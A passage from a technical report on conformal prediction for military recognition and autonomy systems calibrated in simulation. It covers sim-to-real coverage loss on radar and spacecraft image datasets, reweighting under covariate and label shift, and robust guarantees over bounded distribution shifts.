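|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and terrain mix | Same mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Only to supply rare conditions | Yes, if the combat mix can be estimated | Yes | Yes, even without labels |
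| Share of combatants, civilians and decoys | Same mix of true answers (label shift) | Only to supply rare types | Yes, by type of object | Yes | Yes |
| Missing sensor physics, disguise | Same relation between input and truth (concept shift) | No, unless engineers improve the simulator | No | Yes, but its size is hard to justify | Yes, with labels |
| Vehicle types or jamming never simulated | Overlap between P and Q | No, unless engineers add them | No | Yes, if it allows for unseen cases, as total variation does | Yes, if they appear in it |
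| Shared sortie, software version or opponent | Independence | Only if the runs vary what is shared | No | Only if it applies to whole sorties | Yes, counting sorties and not engagements |
| Opponent who reacts to the system | Q does not depend on the system | Only if simulated opponents also search for weaknesses | No | Yes, if it covers everything the opponent can do | Until the opponent changes tactics |

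One combat case can belong in several rows. An enemy who brings an unfamiliar decoy into a town changes the mix of targets, adds an object that the simulator lacks, and may be reacting to the system. "Yes" therefore means that a remedy deals with that row's difference when the others are absent. Real data help in every row, but only if they come from conditions like those of the coming fight, and military programmes lack such data.

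### Evidence from paired radar images

The most direct public dataset for comparing simulated and real military images is SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It contains 1,345 pairs of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. Each pair has a measured image and a simulated image with the same viewing angles. At least some of the measured images come from MSTAR. Researchers commonly train a recogniser on the simulated images and test it on the measured ones.

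Moving from simulation to reality is easier in SAMPLE than it would be in war. Camus and colleagues point out that its creators used detailed information about the real vehicles to make the simulated images match, whereas an enemy vehicle may differ considerably from any available 3D model. The creators also shifted the measured images so that each vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the simulated image. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls this unrealistic because it requires a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. SAMPLE also has no variants within a vehicle type and covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle.

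The simulated ground is less faithful. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes the simulated background as a uniform rough surface, which makes the image's graininess and the brightness of the surroundings visibly different from those in measured images. Recognition gets worse when reflections from the surroundings overwhelm those from the target, so the tests in *IRASNet* (2024) vary the strength of the target relative to its background in measured images, using recognisers trained only on simulated ones.

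The French recogniser described earlier was about 7 percentage points less accurate on MSTAR than in simulation, but that drop alone does not show how much coverage a conformal version would lose. When the network is wrong but scores the true type nearly as high as its chosen one, the prediction set will usually include both, and coverage may hold up. When it is confidently wrong, as in the Air Force test, coverage falls along with accuracy.

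No published study appears to report the coverage of conformal sets calibrated on simulated radar images and tested on measured ones, for either SAMPLE or MSTAR. The closest work is by Chakravarthy and colleagues, whose prediction sets for radar targets allow for objects outside the known types. Their calibration included measured data, so the study does not test a guarantee based on simulation alone. Copley, Finlay and Hiett's *The Uncertain Object* (2024), the paper behind their Dstl talk, studies guarantees on the share of objects that a detector misses and on the accuracy of its bounding boxes, but does not use a simulator.

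The missing experiment could be done with SAMPLE by calibrating on simulated images, then counting how many of the measured images in the usual test split of 539 pairs have prediction sets that contain the true vehicle type. If the images were independent, this would measure coverage near 90% to within about 2.5 percentage points, but images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are not independent, so the uncertainty would be larger. Because SAMPLE's simulated vehicles match the real ones so closely, the loss of coverage would probably be smaller than in combat. For now, the closest measurements come from other fields, including work on images of spacecraft.

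## Measured coverage when calibration images are synthetic

Spacecraft engineers have much the same problem as military ones. They can render any number of images of a satellite, but hardly any photographs taken in orbit come with a reliable record of the satellite's pose. *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset that can be used to measure the consequences. It contains 59,960 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model of it in a laboratory at Stanford.

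One robot arm held the model and another held the camera, while a tracking system recorded the position and orientation of both, to within millimetres and fractions of a degree at close range. The team lit the model with panels that imitate diffuse light reflected from Earth for 6,740 of the photographs, and with a lamp that imitates harsh, direct sunlight for the other 2,791. In two studies from November 2026, researchers calibrated conformal sets on the renderings and counted how often the sets contained the true pose in the photographs.

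SPEED+ suits this purpose because its renderings and photographs differ in appearance but barely in geometry. Both show the same satellite, and Park's team matched the distances and orientations in the renderings to those in the photographs. A loss of coverage therefore comes from differences in light, materials and the camera rather than from unfamiliar poses or a wrong 3D model. The photographs also contain enough information to find the pose. When Park and colleagues trained a network on photographs, its average orientation error was 5 to 6 degrees on other photographs with the same lighting. When they trained it on renderings instead, the average error was 45 degrees in diffuse light and 81 degrees in harsh light.

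The photographs show tracking markers and mounting holes that the renderings lack. The team also discarded harsh-light photographs with too much glare for a person to judge the pose, so the measured losses probably understate the effect of the worst glare.

### Coverage at different nominal levels

Chenni and colleagues used the keypoint score described earlier, which puts a disc around each of 11 predicted points on the satellite. The training and calibration images were all renderings. The table gives the results on photographs.

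| Nominal coverage | Light | Set contains the true pose | Set is empty | Set has poses but not the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Diffuse | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Harsh | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | Diffuse | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 80% | Harsh | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | Diffuse | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | Harsh | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

Lowering the nominal level from 90% to 80% should reduce coverage by about 10 percentage points, but it reduced coverage by 49 points in diffuse light and 55 in harsh light. At a nominal 95%, coverage was 96.6% in diffuse light and 96.8% in harsh light, so nothing seemed wrong at that level.

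This pattern comes from how the scores are spread. About 49% of the diffuse-light photographs score between the 80% and 90% thresholds, a range that contains only 10% of the renderings. Most photographs therefore score worse than most renderings. But the network fails badly on a few renderings, which score even worse, so the 95% threshold is above nearly all the photographs' scores.

The 95% setting worked, but that does not make it safe. Confirming that it worked required labelled photographs, and somewhat larger errors could push many photographs past that threshold too. A real-world trial at a single nominal level can therefore mislead in either direction. Testers learn more if they record the score of every case, because they can then calculate coverage at any level.

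### Flagged and silent failures

The software can treat an empty set as a warning and respond, for example by halting the approach. If the set contains poses but not the true one, the software cannot detect the error from that image. Chenni and colleagues call this a silent failure and consider it more dangerous than an empty set.

If the operator ignores every estimate with an empty set, 88.4% of the diffuse-light photographs remain at a nominal 90% coverage. The set misses the true pose in 9% of those, which is within the permitted 10%. In harsh light, 84.1% of the photographs remain and the miss rate is 21.5%. At a nominal 80%, the miss rate after filtering is 57% in diffuse light and 79% in harsh light. Discarding flagged estimates therefore made up for only the mildest loss of coverage in the table.

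An operator can also use the share of empty sets to detect that the guarantee has failed, without knowing any true poses. An empty set cannot contain the true pose, so if the guarantee held, at most 10% of sets would be empty at a nominal 90%. The actual shares were 11.6% and 15.9%, and the shares at the two looser levels also exceeded their limits. Confirming an excess as small as 11.6% over 10% takes about a thousand independent images. A low share of empty sets does not show that the guarantee holds, because a network can be wrong about all 11 points in a mutually consistent way.

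### Regions of fixed size

Dolgov tested a simpler estimator, one without keypoints, on the same photographs. A standard image network, ResNet-50, feeds a small output network that predicts the satellite's position and orientation directly. The position score is the error in metres, and the orientation score is the angle between the predicted and true orientations. Calibration on 1,000 renderings then gives a sphere around the predicted position and a "cone" of all orientations within a fixed angle of the predicted one.

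In some versions, only the output network was trained on the renderings, and the ResNet-50 kept its weights from training on everyday photographs. In others, which we call adapted, the last stage of the ResNet-50 was also trained on the renderings. Adaptation reduced the average orientation error on renderings from about 60 degrees to 18.

All versions had close to 90% coverage on new renderings. The adapted networks' cones contained the true orientation in only 21–38% of photographs taken in diffuse light and 9–15% of those taken in harsh light. These ranges cover three training runs with augmentation (random changes to the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images) and three without. The runs with augmentation had the highest coverage in diffuse light, but augmentation made little difference in harsh light.

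The networks that had not been adapted had higher coverage, 53–71% in harsh light, but their cones extended 124 to 139 degrees from the prediction and contained about half of all possible orientations. The weakest version, trained on only 4,000 renderings, had the highest coverage in the study, 83–85% in harsh light, but its cones contained about 80% of all orientations. The comparison shows that a network can improve in simulation and lose coverage in reality, because calibration shrinks the regions to match the smaller simulated errors while the real errors fall by less.

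Position coverage in harsh light fell steeply with distance. For the adapted network without augmentation, the sphere contained the true position for 58.4% of satellites closer than 3.8 metres and for 0.1% of those beyond 8.3 metres. The predicted distance barely changed with the true distance, so the network placed far satellites much too close. Coverage still fell, from 35.0% to 0.2%, when the error was measured as a fraction of the distance. Orientation coverage was between 7% and 12% at every distance.

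Dolgov also tried adjusting the adapted networks to the photographs. These networks rescale their internal signals using averages and variances recorded during training. AdaBN replaces these with values computed from unlabelled real images, here half of the photographs for each kind of light. On the other half, the average orientation error fell by about 5 degrees in diffuse light and 9 degrees in harsh light, but coverage rose only to 24–40% and 11–20%, respectively. The cones were still sized from the errors on renderings, and the errors on photographs were still about three to four times as large.

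### Why the two studies differ so much

At the same nominal 90%, on the same harsh-light photographs, coverage was 66% for the keypoint method in one study and 9–15% for the cone in the other. The studies' different success criteria cannot explain the gap, because the keypoint method had to get both position and orientation right, while the cone had to contain only the orientation.

Accuracy accounts for a large part of the difference. The pose estimates in the keypoint study had median orientation errors below 3 degrees on the photographs at the 90% level. Dolgov's adapted networks had median errors of 40 to 53 degrees in diffuse light and 64 to 88 degrees in harsh light, and Dolgov describes the estimator as a diagnostic baseline that is not fit for navigation. Park and colleagues had already seen signs that the type of network matters. They trained three networks on renderings, and the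 one with the smallest orientation errors on photographs produces a heatmap of likely locations for each keypoint, as does the network in the later keypoint study.

The keypoint method's regions also grow without recalibration when the network's confidence falls, whereas a cone of fixed size does not. With a threshold of 2, the method gives a disc of 10 pixels at a confidence of 0.2, and a disc of 40 pixels if glare reduces the confidence to 0.05. This helps only if confidence falls enough when predictions get worse, and the 18.1% of silent failures in harsh light show that it often did not.

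Neither study separates the two effects. Separating them would require applying a fixed-size score and a confidence-based score to the same network. Until someone does this, the coverage loss measured with one recogniser is a poor guide to the loss with another, even with the same simulator and sensor.

### Restyling the calibration images

Chenni and colleagues propose a repair that needs no labelled photographs. It changes the calibration images and leaves the pose network alone.

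1. Train an image-translation model on the renderings and on unlabelled photographs, so that it learns to give a rendering the look of a photograph.
2. Restyle every calibration rendering and keep its label. The label remains correct if the model changes only textures and light, and leaves the satellite's outline and position as they were.
3. Run the pose network on the restyled images, compute the scores and set the threshold in the usual way.
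4. Use that threshold on real photographs.

The team tried two translation models. CycleGAN learns from unmatched collections of images and is trained on the principle that an image translated into the other style and back should resemble the original. DUNIT translates objects separately from their background. Coverage with the two models differed by at most half a percentage point, so the figures here are for CycleGAN.

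With restyled renderings, coverage at a nominal 90% rose from 80.4% to 93.6% in diffuse light and from 66.0% to 92.9% in harsh light, and silent failures fell to 2.9% in both. At a nominal 95%, coverage was slightly too low, at 94.5% in diffuse light and 93.7% in harsh light. Ordinary renderings gave higher coverage at that level, so restyling must have lowered the threshold.

The regions became much larger at the 90% level. In two example photographs, the median disc radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Pose estimates also became less accurate, because the method averages poses sampled from the discs. In diffuse light, the median position error rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres.

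With restyled calibration images, coverage hardly depended on the nominal level. Even at a nominal 70%, it was 92.1% in diffuse light and 87.9% in harsh light. This is probably because most photographs score far below all the thresholds, while the network fails so badly on a few that they score above all of them. Restyling may also add so much glare that some keypoints are harder to find than in a real photograph.

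Chenni's team suggests choosing a lower nominal coverage level to get smaller discs. At a nominal 70%, the radius in the two examples was 26 to 29 pixels, and the pose estimates were about as accurate as without restyling. But the team needed labelled photographs to find that actual coverage at that level was 92% and 88%. An engineer without such photographs would have to choose a nominal error rate of 30% without knowing whether the actual rate was lower.

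The researchers say the repair offers no formal guarantee. Restyled images only approximate real ones, and nobody can measure how much the remaining difference reduces coverage without labelled real images. The test was also favourable because the translation models learned from the same photographs that the team later used for testing, though without their labels. Before a real mission, engineers might have only a few images from a ground facility, and coverage could fall again in conditions that those images do not include.

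### A guarantee that survived the move to real rooms

Calibration in simulation sometimes works. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used simulated rooms to calibrate a detector that draws three-dimensional boxes around obstacles, then ran it on a four-legged robot crossing a real room full of chairs. Each simulated room's score was the smallest margin the boxes needed to enclose every obstacle visible from each sampled position. The threshold for 85% of rooms was 0.73 metres. With boxes enlarged by that margin, the robot crossed without a collision in 90% of 30 real chair arrangements.

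Thirty trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since 27 successes are compatible with a true rate from 73% to 98%. Avoiding a collision is also easier than detecting every obstacle, because a robot can fail to detect a chair and still not hit it.

Dixit and colleagues compared their method with a conformal threshold based on errors averaged over positions as well as rooms, which gave a margin of only 0.02 metres. With that margin, the robot overlooked an obstacle in every real-room trial and hit a chair in half of them. The threshold had already missed too many obstacles in simulation, because the planner took the robot to positions where the detector did worse than average. Its failure in the real room is therefore only weak evidence about the move from simulation to reality. The success of their own method's larger margin is more informative. A score based on the worst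 position gives a larger margin than most positions need, and some of the excess can cover differences between simulated and real rooms. It probably also helped that the chairs stood still and that the robot used a depth sensor, which is less sensitive to lighting and surface texture than an ordinary camera.

Other experiments with synthetic images do not isolate the loss of coverage. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), for example, trained its runway detectors only on synthetic images but used a mixture of real and synthetic images in its conformal experiments.

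### From a model satellite to an enemy vehicle

A vehicle recogniser calibrated on renderings could be wrong with high confidence on real images, because the way coverage failed on SPEED+ is not specific to satellites.

These percentages do not carry over to combat. SPEED+ shows a single object of known shape, usually against stars, the Earth or a dark background, and nobody is trying to hide it. Even its "real" images show a model in a laboratory, although Park and colleagues found a similar spread of errors on 25 photographs from the satellite's flight. Combat adds the differences in targets and surroundings described earlier, so the same network and score would probably lose more coverage.

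In radar recognition, a small change in the test can greatly reduce accuracy. Camus and colleagues cite recognisers that were trained on the simulated half of the SAMPLE dataset and correctly identified almost 95% of its measured images. Accuracy dropped to 66% in a slightly harder version of the task. Both figures measure accuracy rather than coverage.

Restyling is the hardest part to transfer. Radar researchers have used similar translation models to make simulated training images more realistic, with accuracy of almost 95%. Camus and colleagues object that these models need real measurements, which may be impossible to obtain, and cannot refine images of target types absent from their training data. An army could restyle simulated images of vehicles it owns or has captured, but probably not those of a new enemy vehicle.

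Pose labels for satellites are also easier to preserve during image translation than type labels for vehicles. The pose label stays correct as long as the satellite's outline stays in place. The radar images of a T-62 and a T-72 may differ only in small details, so a translation model that blurs or invents such details can make a calibration image's label wrong.

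## Reweighting simulated cases to match deployment

When simulated cases are realistic but occur in the wrong proportions, engineers can give more weight to those that are more common in combat than in simulation. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this and keep the coverage guarantee. Its method, weighted conformal prediction, requires the likelihood ratio w(x) between combat and simulation for each input x.

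1. Compute the nonconformity score of each of the n simulated calibration cases, as before, and also its likelihood ratio.
2. For a new case with input x, compute w(x). The score of its true answer is unknown, so place this weight at a score of infinity.
3. Divide every weight by the total, W = w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x), so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up their weights, and stop when the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold τ. If all n calibration cases together fall short of 1 − α, the threshold is infinite.
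5. Output every answer that scores no higher than τ.

If every ratio is 1, each case has weight 1/(n+1) and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction. Any constant factor in the ratios cancels in step 3, so the engineer only needs to know their relative sizes.

### Why the weights restore coverage

The ordinary proof relies on the new case being equally likely to hold any rank, which fails when some kinds of case are more common in combat than in simulation. Suppose that 20% of simulated missions and 60% of combat missions take place at dusk, and the rest by day. We are given one simulated and one combat mission, one at dusk and the other by day, but don't know which is which. The probability of drawing a dusk mission from combat and a day mission from simulation is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The dusk mission is therefore six times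 as likely as the day mission to be the one from combat. The likelihood ratios, which are 3 for dusk and 0.5 for day as in the earlier dust example, also differ by a factor of six.

The same reasoning works for n + 1 cases. The probability of seeing them with case j as the new one is the product of all their probabilities under P, multiplied by w(xⱼ). The product of the probabilities is the same whichever case is new, so it cancels. Case j is therefore the new one with probability w(xⱼ)/W. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability.

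The new score therefore behaves like a draw from all n + 1 scores with these weights, so it is at or below their weighted 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unknown new score with infinity in step 2 does not change whether the new score is at or below the quantile, so the guarantee still holds.

The team tried the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that NASA wing sections make in an airflow, resampling the test cases so their conditions differed from those in the calibration data. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time on average. Weighted intervals that used the true ratios contained it 90.8% of the time.

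### An example with dusk and day missions

An engineer simulates 1,000 missions of an uncrewed ground vehicle, 200 at dusk and 800 by day. Ten of the dusk missions fail (5%) and eight of the day missions (1%), so the simulated failure rate is 1.8%. In combat, 60% of missions take place at dusk. With weights of 3 and 0.5, the failure rate becomes

(10 × 3 + 8 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 3.4%.

The conformal calculation also includes the new mission's own weight. Let the score be the robustness with its sign reversed, so that failed missions score above zero, and let α be 4%. For a new dusk mission, the total weight is 1,003, of which successful simulated missions account for 966, or 96.3%. This exceeds 96%, so the threshold is at most zero. The same holds for a new day mission. The engineer can therefore promise that at least 96% of combat missions will succeed, on average over possible calibration sets.

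Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer runs. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25) = 500.

Tibshirani and colleagues checked this formula by running the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the number of calibration cases reduced to the effective sample size. The ordinary method's coverage then varied between splits about as much as the weighted method's.

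An engineer who knows the combat mix beforehand can avoid this problem by simulating 600 dusk and 400 day missions, which makes every weight 1. Reweighting is more useful when the runs are too slow to repeat, when the mix changes after calibration, or when the simulator has no setting for what differs.

Now suppose the simulator leaves out the glare of a low sun, and the true failure rate at dusk is 15%. The combat failure rate is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 1% = 9.4%, but the weighted calculation still gives 3.4% because the simulation produces too few dusk failures. The engineer counts each one three times, but would have to count it nine times to get 9.4%.

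In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting works for any kind of shift if the ratio depends on the true outcome as well as the input. But to learn that the right weight for a dusk failure is 9, the engineer would need data from dusk combat missions whose outcomes are known.

### Large weights and missing conditions

The threshold is finite only if α is at least w(x)/W, the new case's share of the total weight. The weights average about 1, so the smallest usable α is roughly w(x)/n. In the example, this minimum is 0.30% for a dusk mission and 0.05% for a day mission, compared with 0.10% without weights.

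The limit rises quickly when the simulator rarely produces a condition that is common in combat. If only 10 of the 1,000 simulated missions were at dusk, each of those 10 would have a weight of 60. The effective sample size would be 28, and the smallest usable α for a dusk mission would be 5.7%, even if every simulated mission had succeeded.

A condition that never occurs in simulation has no finite ratio. The theorem therefore requires overlap, meaning that anything that can happen in combat must have some probability of happening in the simulator. Suppose that some combat missions take place at night but the simulator includes only day and dusk. If the software recognises night as new, it can give it an infinite weight, and the prediction set then contains every answer. Otherwise, there is no guarantee at night.

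Wang and Goel (2026) use a constructed example in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* to show that weights can be very large even when the total variation distance is small. In a military version, a type of camouflage might appear in 0.001% of simulated cases and about 1% of combat cases. The distance between the two distributions is then about 0.01, but the weight for targets with that camouflage is about 1,000.

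### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled data

When the engineer doesn't know the combat mix, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish simulated inputs from deployment inputs. This requires sensor data from deployment but no labels for what the data show. If the classifier gives a probability p that an input comes from deployment, the ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of simulated and combat missions, a perfect estimate of p would be 0.75 at dusk and 1/3 by day, which recovers the weights 3 and 0.5.

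In the wing-noise experiment, estimated weights did as well as true ones, with average coverage of 91.0% for both classifiers tested. But those data had just five input variables, and the shift affected only two of them.

Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds exactly for the distribution that the estimated weights represent, so coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between that distribution and the true Q. Suppose the engineer estimates that 60% of combat missions are at dusk, but the true share is 80%. The distance is 0.2, so coverage could be as much as 20 percentage points too low. In the example, however, the failure rate rises only from 3.4% to 4.2%.

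*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the bound can be so pessimistic because an error in the weights affects coverage only to the extent that it is related to the scores. In an experiment with five input variables, a logistic regression gave weights whose distribution was 0.02 to 0.06 from the true one, but this changed coverage by at most half a percentage point.

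A more flexible estimator, based on local densities, was 0.19 away and also barely changed coverage. But its largest weight was about 36, while the true maximum was about 4. Guarding against an unlucky calibration set then required a margin of 20 percentage points, which can't be added to a 90% target because the total would exceed 100%.

### Rendered and real images

These methods work poorly if the classifier compares whole images, because it can distinguish nearly every rendering from a photograph, as Argüello Ron and colleagues found. A perfect classifier would give every rendering a weight near zero and every photograph a weight near infinity.

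Suppose an engineer limits the classifier's probabilities to between 1% and 99%, as Tibshirani's team did when one of their classifiers produced infinite weights. Each of 1,000 renderings then has a weight of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, for a total of about 10. The new photograph has a weight of 99, which is 91% of all the weight, so the prediction set contains every possible answer for any α below 91%.

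Some versions of the method leave out the new case's weight. All 1,000 renderings then have the same weight, so the threshold is the same as without weighting, and coverage can fall as far as it did on the spacecraft photographs. This problem can't be detected from the effective sample size, which is still 1,000.

Engineers can instead compare simulation and deployment using a few variables that describe the scene. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a shift comes entirely from one simple cause, the ratio for that cause is enough. A simulator records the light, weather and range in every run, and a vehicle's logs may contain similar information. The ratio of two mixes of light and weather is far easier to estimate than the ratio of two distributions of images. Weighting by these variables corrects the mix of conditions, but it doesn't correct any difference between simulated and real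 images of the same condition, such as dusk.

### Allowing for an unlucky calibration set

Weighted conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, derived the first training-conditional bounds for the method. They found that weighting makes coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. If no ratio exceeds B, the shortfall in coverage is at most of order B√(ln(1/δ)/n), where δ is again the permitted chance of an unlucky set. The bound contains an unknown constant, so an engineer cannot use it to certify a system.

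Pournaderi's 2026 paper removes the constant. It also shows that the reduction in the calibration set's effective size depends mainly on the average ratio among the fraction α of deployment cases with the highest ratios, and much less on the single largest ratio. Suppose targets under netting make up 0.05% of simulated cases and about 1% of combat cases. Their ratio is 21, and everything else has a ratio of 0.99. With α = 5%, the average over the highest 5% of combat cases is 5.2. Reweighting therefore has about the same effect as making the calibration set 5 times smaller, rather than 21 times. In the dusk example, the highest ratio applies to 60% of combat missions, so averaging over the highest 5% still gives the highest ratio.

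Another approach is to discard simulated cases so that the rest match the combat mix. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) does this with rejection sampling, which keeps each case with probability w(x)/B. In the dusk example B is 3, so the engineer keeps all 200 dusk missions and a random sixth of the day missions. About 333 missions remain, 60% of them at dusk, and the engineer can apply the ordinary binomial bound to the failures among them.

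The table shows what the 1,000 simulated missions can support with each method.

| Method | Bound on the combat failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Weighted threshold with Pournaderi's margin | 7.0% |
| Separate binomial bounds for dusk and day, combined in the combat mix | 6.2% |
| Rejection sampling with 11 failures in 333 missions | 5.4% |
| 1,000 new simulated missions, 60% at dusk, with 34 failures | 4.5% |

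A disadvantage of rejection sampling is that the bound depends on chance. An engineer who keeps none of the eight day failures gets a bound of 5.0%, and a colleague who keeps two of them gets 5.8%. All the bounds in the table are above the 3.4% estimate, as they should be, but below 9.4%, the true rate if the simulator misrepresents dusk.

Engineers can also clip the weights, replacing every weight above some cap with the cap. This reduces the influence of a few heavily weighted cases but undercounts them. To correct for this, Wang and Goel raise the coverage target by the average amount cut from the weights, which they estimate from unlabelled data. They also fit the clipped ratio directly, because fitting the full ratio and clipping it afterwards lets the classifier overfit to rare cases.

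For the targets under netting, capping the weights at 5 raises the target level by 0.05% × (21 − 5), or 0.8 percentage points, which is acceptable. In the dusk example, capping them at 2 would raise it by 20% × (3 − 2), or 20 points. Clipping is therefore practical only if the heavily weighted conditions are rare in combat as well as in simulation.

Pournaderi compared the methods by the width of their prediction intervals. When only a small share of deployment cases had the highest ratios, combining clipping with rejection sampling gave the narrowest intervals with 2,000 calibration cases. With 20,000, the weighted threshold gave the narrowest intervals in seven of eight settings. When high ratios were common, rejection sampling did better, as it does in the dusk example.

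For rare groups and up to 5,000 cases, ignoring the weights and subtracting the total variation distance from α often worked just as well. If netting is rare in combat, the engineer may therefore not need weights. With or without them, the overall guarantee then provides little information about targets under netting.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the error from an unlucky calibration set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n only if the average squared ratio is finite. Halving the error then takes four times as many simulated cases. If extreme ratios are common enough to make that average infinite, halving the error takes more, for instance eight times as many. Extra simulation therefore reduces this error least when combat concentrates on conditions the simulator seldom produces.

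### Weights for a changed mix of targets

Under label shift, the weights depend on the object's true type. In the earlier example, 80% of vehicles in simulation and 30% in a town were military, so a military vehicle has a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and a civilian one 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The new vehicle's type is unknown, so the recogniser tests each possible type using the weight the vehicle would have if it were that type.

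Engineers can estimate the new mix without labels if they know how often the recogniser confuses the types. Suppose it labels 95% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones as military. If it labels 35.5% of the vehicles in the town as military, the true military share must be 30%. This works only if the recogniser confuses them at the same rates in combat as in simulation.

Each type has only one weight, so uncertainty in the weights is easier to handle than uncertainty in a ratio that varies from image to image. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) computes an interval for each weight and uses the most cautious threshold that weights in those intervals would give.

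### Temporal-logic rules for ships and robots

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to a decision component, with funding from the US military. The software learns a rule in signal temporal logic that sorts trajectories into two classes. One dataset contains normal and anomalous ship behaviour, and the other shows a simulated robot arm placing a block in a basket. One learned rule for ships requires one coordinate to fall to 38.6 or below at a certain time and the other to stay at 24.1 or above during an earlier period. Such a rule is easier for a person to read and check than a neural network.

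The team first learns a rule from trajectories recorded under normal conditions, then refines it with a small labelled set that is closer to deployment. They estimate the ratio by comparing how near a trajectory's neighbours are in the two datasets, so a trajectory with close neighbours in the deployment data and only distant ones in the training data gets a high weight. They clip the weights and stop refining when the effective sample size settles. They then calibrate with the weighted threshold, using a score that is high when the rule is confidently wrong.

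Refinement made the prediction sets smaller and moved coverage closer to its target on both datasets. But with the refined rule, weighted and standard conformal prediction gave almost the same results. The researchers suggest that refinement had already brought the calibration and deployment scores close together, leaving little for the weights to correct. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for retraining on some deployment data than for reweighting.

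The study's threshold also omits the new case's weight at infinity, so the exact marginal guarantee does not apply. The effect on coverage is small with many calibration cases, but with ten equally weighted cases and a 90% target, average coverage would be 9/11, or about 82%.

Wang and colleagues can assume covariate shift because their label is whether the trajectory satisfies a specification, so identical trajectories always have the same label. A navy that wants to know whether an approaching boat is hostile cannot make this assumption, because a fishing boat and an attacker may follow the same path.

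## Guarantees over a bounded set of possible shifts

Reweighting cannot correct for concept shift or for events that the simulator never produces. For a robust guarantee, the engineer instead chooses a threshold that works for every deployment distribution Q within a distance ε, the shift budget, of the simulation distribution P. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues worked out the general method in *Robust Validation* (2020). They prefer it to reweighting partly because covariate shift is often no more plausible than other kinds of shift, especially when some causes are unobserved.

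### Calibrating at a stricter level

The planner that predicts where an approaching vehicle will go was calibrated on 99 simulated encounters with α = 0.1, so its threshold was the 90th smallest error. To allow for a total variation distance of up to 0.05 between simulated and real encounters, the engineer can use the 95th smallest error instead. The error on a new simulated encounter stays within this threshold with probability 95%. By the total variation inequality, the error on a real encounter does so with probability at least 90%, for every Q within that distance.

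In general, the ordinary threshold guarantees coverage of only 1 − α − ε, so the engineer instead calibrates at level 1 − α + ε by taking the ⌈(n+1)(1 − α + ε)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold.

A less strict level would not be enough. Total variation distance is also the smallest share of cases that must be replaced to turn P into Q, so an opponent with a budget of 0.05 can pick 5% of all encounters, choosing ones in which the vehicle would have stayed just inside the planner's disc, and make it leave the disc in all of them.

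The guarantee is no longer useful once ε reaches α. If both are 0.1, the engineer would have to calibrate at 100%, but cannot learn the largest possible error from any finite number of encounters. If ε is above 0.1, the opponent can make the error arbitrarily large in more than a tenth of encounters, so no finite threshold gives 90% coverage.

When ε is just below α, the guarantee exists but needs many runs. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) derive the minimum number of runs in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. For total variation distance, it is 1/(α − ε) − 1, rounded up. The table shows this minimum for α = 0.01.

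| Shift budget ε | Calibration level | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 199 |
| 0.009 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.0099 | 99.99% | 9,999 |
| 0.01 or more | 100% | No number is enough |

With ε = 0.009 and 999 runs, the threshold is the worst of the 999 scores. If all 999 missions met the requirement, the marginal bound on the probability of failure in combat is 0.1% for the simulated missions plus 0.9% for the shift, or 1%. To state the same 1% bound with 95% confidence, the team would need 2,995 missions without a failure.

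### Other measures of distance

Total variation distance is an f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average over P of f(w), where w is the likelihood ratio of a case and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(w) to ½|w − 1| gives total variation distance, w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ½(w − 1)² gives a version of the χ² divergence.

Cauchois and colleagues show that the worst case is easy to compute for the whole family. Suppose a threshold covers a share β of simulated cases, and an opponent wants to lower this to a share z in combat. The opponent gets there at the least cost in divergence by making all covered cases rarer by the same factor, z/β, and all uncovered cases more common by the same factor, (1 − z)/(1 − β). Any uneven change costs more because f is convex. The lowest coverage within the budget, g(β), is therefore the smallest z for which

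β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

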